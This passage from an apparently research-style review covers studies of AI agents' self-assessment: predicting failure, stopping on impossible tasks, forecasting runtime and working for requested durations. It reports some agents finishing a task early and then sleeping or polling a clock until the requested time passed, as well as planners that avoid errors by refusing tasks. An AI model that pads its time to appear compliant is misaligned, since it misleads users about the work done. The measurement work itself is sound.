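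In these newer tests, models answer questions about a task before, during or after working on it, but none of the tests gives a model a series of its own earlier successes and failures. The tests show that later models are still overconfident, but not whether they learn from failure better than Sonnet 3.5 did.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can lose confidence because the task looks hard or because the current attempt is going badly. The difference matters when the agent is deciding whether to start again, because a fresh attempt can escape a bad start but won't make the task easier. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these two causes by having an agent try each ALFWorld task six times. Comparing the agent's average confidence across tasks shows whether it recognises hard tasks, while comparing its confidence in successful and failed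 attempts at the same task shows whether it can tell how an attempt is going.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts before further training. With greedy decoding, it estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% on the first step of each of 64 tasks. After feedback from the environment, it could tell hard tasks from easy ones quite well, with an AUROC of 0.825 over the first three steps. It was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones within the same task, with an AUROC of 0.606, and only 20 tasks had both successes and failures to compare. Further training, which changed the weights, let the agent recognise hard tasks at the first step, but on ALFWorld it didn't clearly improve the agent's judgement of individual attempts.

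So even this small agent had useful information about difficulty that was missing from its first estimate. Hathidara also tested the untrained model on recorded episodes from three environments, where its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. Those near-chance results may be less informative about its judgement, because the analysis counted missing or badly formatted estimates as 50%. In one WebShop test, only 8% of its replies had the right format.

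Measuring confidence over a whole episode has another problem, because failed episodes usually last longer and a late step is therefore itself a sign of failure. In Hathidara's live test, a rule that lowered the estimated chance of success at every step, using only the step count, had a higher AUROC than the agent's own confidence. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different tasks after the same number of tool calls, but their figures still don't separate the difficulty of the task from the progress of the attempt.

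### Persisting with hopeless tasks

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing the tools that every successful model had used. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed that about 95% were impossible. The prompt told each model to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Attempts that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as those that stopped early, depending on the model.

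Private reasoning helped only some of the models. It lowered the rate of wrongly continuing by 14.6 percentage points for two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. So turning on reasoning might well change the results of the contract experiment, but it wouldn't necessarily improve them.

One problem affects all these rates. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 gave correct answers to 223 of the impossible tasks, perhaps from memory. They also report that it wrongly continued on exactly 223 tasks, and the two counts match for the other models too. Either the models were right to continue every time they did, which would contradict the figures on failed attempts, or the counts are mislabelled.

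When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the rate of wrongly continuing fell as low as 2.6%. But a planner that refused every task would score 0%, so this rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from caution. *AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, for instance because necessary information is missing. An agent that always acts or always holds back gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models were 21 percentage points more accurate on tasks they should carry out than on tasks where they should hold back.

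In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded attempts to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked at each step whether the attempt could still succeed within its budget. In failing attempts, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. Stopping as soon as a model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but it would also have ended some attempts that went on to succeed, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant's judgments would have saved the most tokens but included the most false alarms. Opus 4.7 had the fewest false alarms and the smallest savings.

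### How a wrong estimate could affect retries

None of these experiments followed an agent that estimated its chances, failed, and then chose whether to retry the same task. In the contract experiment, every offer was a new task. We can therefore only infer how a wrong estimate would affect such retries, but a simple model shows how it could cause both kinds of mistake.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a task is possible for it. If the task is possible, each attempt succeeds with probability p. After k failures, the probability that the task is possible should be

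$$\frac{0.9\,(1-p)^k}{0.9\,(1-p)^k + 0.1}$$

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is p times this. An agent that ignores its failures never makes the calculation. With p at 80%, it keeps putting its chances at 72% and will retry an impossible task until something else stops it. GPT-4.1's flat estimates suggest that some models might behave this way, as do the loops in OdysseyArena, where agents repeated actions that had just failed.

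An overconfident agent that does learn from failure can make the opposite mistake and give up too early. If it believes that p is 80%, then after three failures it should put the chance of success on the next attempt at about 5%, because it would have solved an easy task by now. Suppose it gives up at anything below 10%. If the task is possible but hard, with a true p of 30%, the first three attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and the agent will abandon a task that it would probably have solved within another two attempts. An agent that knew p was 30% would still estimate a 23% chance of success on the next attempt and continue.

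If the agent then notes that the task is impossible, it may abandon it for good, as agent 12 did with jumping.

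## AgentTime: estimating and controlling working time

An agent may have to estimate how long a task will take, or work for as long as its user asks. A language model has no internal clock, and nothing in its context shows how much time passes between the tokens it produces. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of generating 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 through a company's API and 20 on a home computer. The model can't tell which of these setups it is running on.

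An agent can make up for this by reading the time from text. It can run a command that prints the time, and its tools often return timestamps or remarks such as "Finished in 2.34s". But it gets this information only when it runs a command or calls a tool. If it reasons for ten minutes before its first command, nothing in its context shows that ten minutes have passed.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests three separate skills: predicting how long a task will take (forecasting), estimating how long a finished run took (retrospection), and working for the length of time the user requested (duration-following). An agent that keeps checking a clock can stop after exactly the requested hour without any idea how long the task needed.

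All three concern the agent's own runtime. When researchers say an AI system can do "four-hour tasks", they usually mean tasks that take a skilled person four hours, which is a measure of difficulty. The agent's runtime can be very different. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch, which could take a person hours or days. Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5. For one program, a compiler called LuaJIT, Claude Fable 5 estimated that it would need 480 minutes and that a skilled person would need 240,000, or about two years of full-time work.

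### Forecasts before the work

Garikaparthi gave 68 short tasks, from a "hello world" program to an essay, to GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need and then did the task. GPT-5's estimates averaged 7.0 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. The paper's main claim, that models overestimate by 4 to 7 times, fits these two models but not the open ones, which underestimated more often than they overestimated.

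An estimate can also become more accurate without better judgement. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to the work taking longer at high effort, which brought the actual time closer to the forecast.

Another test asked which of two tasks would take longer. The models got almost every randomly chosen pair right, but the durations in those pairs often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi assembled 26 harder pairs, including 11 counter-intuitive ones in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner. For example, writing a cache took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled as easier took 10.1. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11, which suggests that it judged duration by how difficult a task sounded.

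This evidence is weak. A model that guesses would score this badly 3.3% of the time, and at least one of four guessing models would do so about 12% of the time. The other three models scored 45% to 55%, close to chance. Some pairs were also nearly tied, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4. The safest conclusion is that models can order tasks by duration when the durations differ a lot, but not when they are close.

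Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on longer work. AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering science questions, programming, computer use and research. Each agent forecast its runtime in minutes, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. To measure the typical miss, they averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale. For forecasts F and runtimes T on n tasks,

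$$D = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\ln\frac{F_i}{T_i}\Big|\Big)$$

A forecast of twice or half the actual runtime counts as a miss by a factor of 2, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
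| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. These agents overestimate it, though only Sol does so by a large factor. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use, so agents don't overestimate every kind of effort.

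The forecasts did rise with the length of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

$$\ln F = \alpha + \beta \ln T$$

in which β is 1 if forecasts grow in proportion to runtime and 0 if the agent gives the same forecast whatever the task. It was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. In an earlier study on ProgramBench alone, β was only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, and both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus looked well calibrated, with an average forecast of 99 minutes against 85 in fact, only because its runs happened to average about what it always guessed. The newer agents may be better at this, but AgentTime's tasks also differ far more from one another, which makes short and long ones easier to tell apart.

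### Estimates after the work

Without a clock, an agent misjudges how long it worked, even after it has finished. Garikaparthi found that GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken it 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for agent tasks that had run for ten minutes.

Agents estimate their working time much more accurately when they can consult the record of their session. In AgentTime, each agent estimated how long 23 of its own finished runs had taken. With time cues still in the transcript, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and those of Astra and Fable reached about 2.6.

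Missing timestamps may not explain the whole decline, because the stripped version also left out the model's private reasoning. Ten of the 23 tasks were GPQA Diamond science questions, which mostly require reasoning, so on those the model lost most of the record of its work. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from these questions. On the other tasks, the typical miss without time cues was between 1.4 and 2.0.

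In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in the transcript correlated slightly better with the true runtime than the agents' own reports did. The correlations were 0.91 for the event count and 0.86 for the reports in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex. The agents may therefore be inferring time largely from the amount of text in their context.

### Working for the requested time

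For the duration-following experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instructed agents to work on each task for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Every agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration was usually four times the next shortest, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment measured each run. The agent could check a clock, but nothing stopped it when the requested time was up.

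| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the request | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Too early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Too late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical miss | 1.18× | 1.77× | 2.86× |
| Increase in working time for a request 16 times longer | 12.1× | 5.0× | 1.9× |

The last row compares runs of the same task, because harder tasks were also given longer requested times. It comes from fitting working time to requested time in the same way that forecasts were fitted to runtime. With a slope of β, requesting 16 times as much time multiplies working time by 16^β. For Astra, β is 0.90, so working time is multiplied by 12.1.

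The 5% rule is very strict for short requests. If the user asks for 75 seconds, the agent must finish within 4 seconds of that, and a single call to the model can take longer than 4 seconds. Of Astra's 247 misses, 167 were overruns on a task's shortest request. The size of the typical miss is therefore a fairer measure, and it ranks the agents in the same order.

Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, usually after about 30% of the requested time. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the request. That could be a choice rather than an inability to control its time, because an agent that has answered a science question has little reason to keep going for another 19 minutes. On five benchmarks of open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, Fable's β was 0.77, compared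 with 0.16 on the other 13. At those values, a request for 16 times as long would make it work about 8.5 times as long on the open-ended benchmarks and 1.6 times as long on the others. It still stopped early on open-ended work; on one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150.

The overruns are better evidence that Fable loses track of time. In one run, the user asked it to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before first looking at the clock, and started counting from that reading. It then said it would pace itself against the 75-second window, and answered after 15 minutes.

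Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness could have caused the difference. The researchers therefore ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes:

| | Within 5% of the request | β |
|---|---|---|
| Fable in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fable in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |

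Changing the model shifted β by about 0.7, while changing the harness shifted it by about 0.15. In Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the harness made most of the difference. Astra's share of punctual runs did fall by more than half in Claude Code, but the swapped runs also went through an outside service that forwards requests to the model's provider. In its usual harness, Astra was on time in 12 of 20 runs without that service and 7 of 20 with it, so the delay the service adds to each request could account for part of the drop.

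### Punctual runs and useful work

An agent can finish exactly on time without having worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified the transcripts of 158 Astra runs and found 14 (9%) in which the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. All 14 were among the 49 runs in which Astra had a practical task and finished on time, so it slept in 29% of those. The remaining runs include science questions and runs that missed the requested time. In 24 of the 49, Astra rechecked earlier work, and in 11 it was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time runs with practical tasks. Fable was still working in all 4 of its runs of this kind, but 4 is too few to compare.

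Rechecking can be useful, so only the sleeping is clearly idle time. Agents can also fill time in other ways. For example, when asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

Working longer also did little to raise scores. Astra worked about 12 times longer when given a task's longest time request than when given its shortest. Its score was the same on 64% of tasks and higher on 23%, so it was lower on about 13%. Each request had only one run, so some of these changes must be luck. If luck raises scores as often as it lowers them, the extra time brought a real improvement on only about a tenth of the tasks. The other two agents had similar results. Exceptions include a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for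 60.

Many of these tasks have a definite answer, which an agent either finds early or not at all. More time helps much more on work without a natural end. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours and no passing score. All six models tested under different time limits did better with more time. On five tasks, allowing the full time limit instead of half raised the scores of a Claude Opus model and a GPT Sol model by 10 points. The benchmark's design favours this result, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already got two-thirds of the way to the estimated maximum score.

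A time limit only sets a maximum, and models differed in how much of it they used. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the available time on average and Fable 5.1 used 65%. The Claude models stopped at about the same share of the limit regardless of its length, so they worked longer when they had more time, as Fable did on AgentTime's open-ended tasks. Cole and colleagues also found that the stated limit could change an agent's score even if the agent never ran out of time. An agent may treat the limit as a hint about how much effort the user expects.

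### Correcting forecasts with past durations

Every AgentTime run began in a fresh session, so z, in the notation of the first section, was empty. An agent that had overestimated a hundred tasks would forecast the next one with no record of those errors. A past duration can correct a later forecast only if the harness or the agent records it and puts it back into the context.

The correction could be simple. Let B be the average ratio of forecast to runtime in the agent's records, calculated on a logarithmic scale. A corrected forecast is then

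$$F' = \frac{F}{B}$$

For Sol, B is about 3, so a forecast of 15 minutes becomes 5. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, this correction would reduce its typical miss from 3.8 to about 2.6. For Astra, B is 1.4 and the typical miss would only fall from 2.9 to about 2.8, because its forecasts are sometimes too long and sometimes too short. Improving them would require a record of how long similar tasks had taken. Garikaparthi recommends this kind of record to developers, who could log the actual duration of each type of task and look it up instead of asking the model.

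No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents forecast better in later episodes when they have a record of their own runtimes, though a few have come close.

Garikaparthi ran a small trial within a single context. GPT-5 estimated and completed five tasks, learned how far off it had been on one of them, and then estimated five new ones. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to a factor of 2.3. But the new tasks may have been easier to estimate, and the trial had no control group without feedback. GPT-5 was still wrong by a factor of two to four on individual tasks.

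She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, did carry durations across episodes with frozen weights, but the durations were those of outside processes. The agent starts a command on a simulated computer cluster, decides how long to sleep, and then checks whether the command has finished. The three commands take 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. At the start of each episode, the prompt lists how long the agent waited in earlier episodes and how often it had to check. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

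$$n \, e^{(c - d)/d}$$

where n is the number of checks, d is how long the command really takes, and c is how long it takes the agent to find out that the command has finished. The exponent is therefore the unnecessary delay as a share of the command's duration. If a command takes 45 seconds and the agent checks once, after 90, it scores e¹, or 2.7. A single check at exactly the right moment scores 1.

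Over 12 episodes, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 made good guesses from the start and changed little, while a Qwen3 model always waited 60 seconds. She et al. conclude that models can calibrate themselves from their history. However, the prompt told the agent to begin with a cautious wait and then cut the last successful wait by roughly 10% to 20%. An agent can follow that rule without estimating anything, and the researchers did not run a control with a missing or false history.

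A longer run with another model, kimi-k2, shows how such a history can mislead. For the command that takes 45 seconds on average, the model gradually shortened its wait from 90 seconds to 45. It then reasoned that the system had become more efficient and cut the wait to 40, although the simulated command had not become faster. The history listed only the agent's own waits, and the model mistook them for measurements of the system.

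Records of past runs can also be used to make forecasts without giving them to the agent. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained small statistical models on records of earlier runs to predict how many tokens an agent would use. With GPT-5.4 on software repairs, the models' forecasts before the start missed by 144,000 tokens on average, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. During the run, the errors were 80,000 and 126,000. Averaged over four points in the run, the agent's predictions were only about 6% more accurate than always predicting the median of past runs. However, these forecasts were of tokens rather than time, and the learning took place in the statistical models rather than the agent.

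AgentTime's data would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could give an agent its forecasts and actual runtimes for half of the tasks, then have it forecast the other half. One control would have no record, and another would have the same runtimes matched to the wrong tasks. If the agent forecast equally well with the mismatched record, it would have learned only that its forecasts are generally too high. Similarly, some models in the contract experiment became more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks they could solve.

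Such a record would have to include the provider's speed, the reasoning effort and the harness along with the task and the time, because runtime depends on all three and any of them can change between episodes. In the harness swap, Fable's runs in Codex took a median of 1.7 times as long as its runs on the same tasks in Claude Code, so durations logged in one harness would have been poor predictors of durations in the other.
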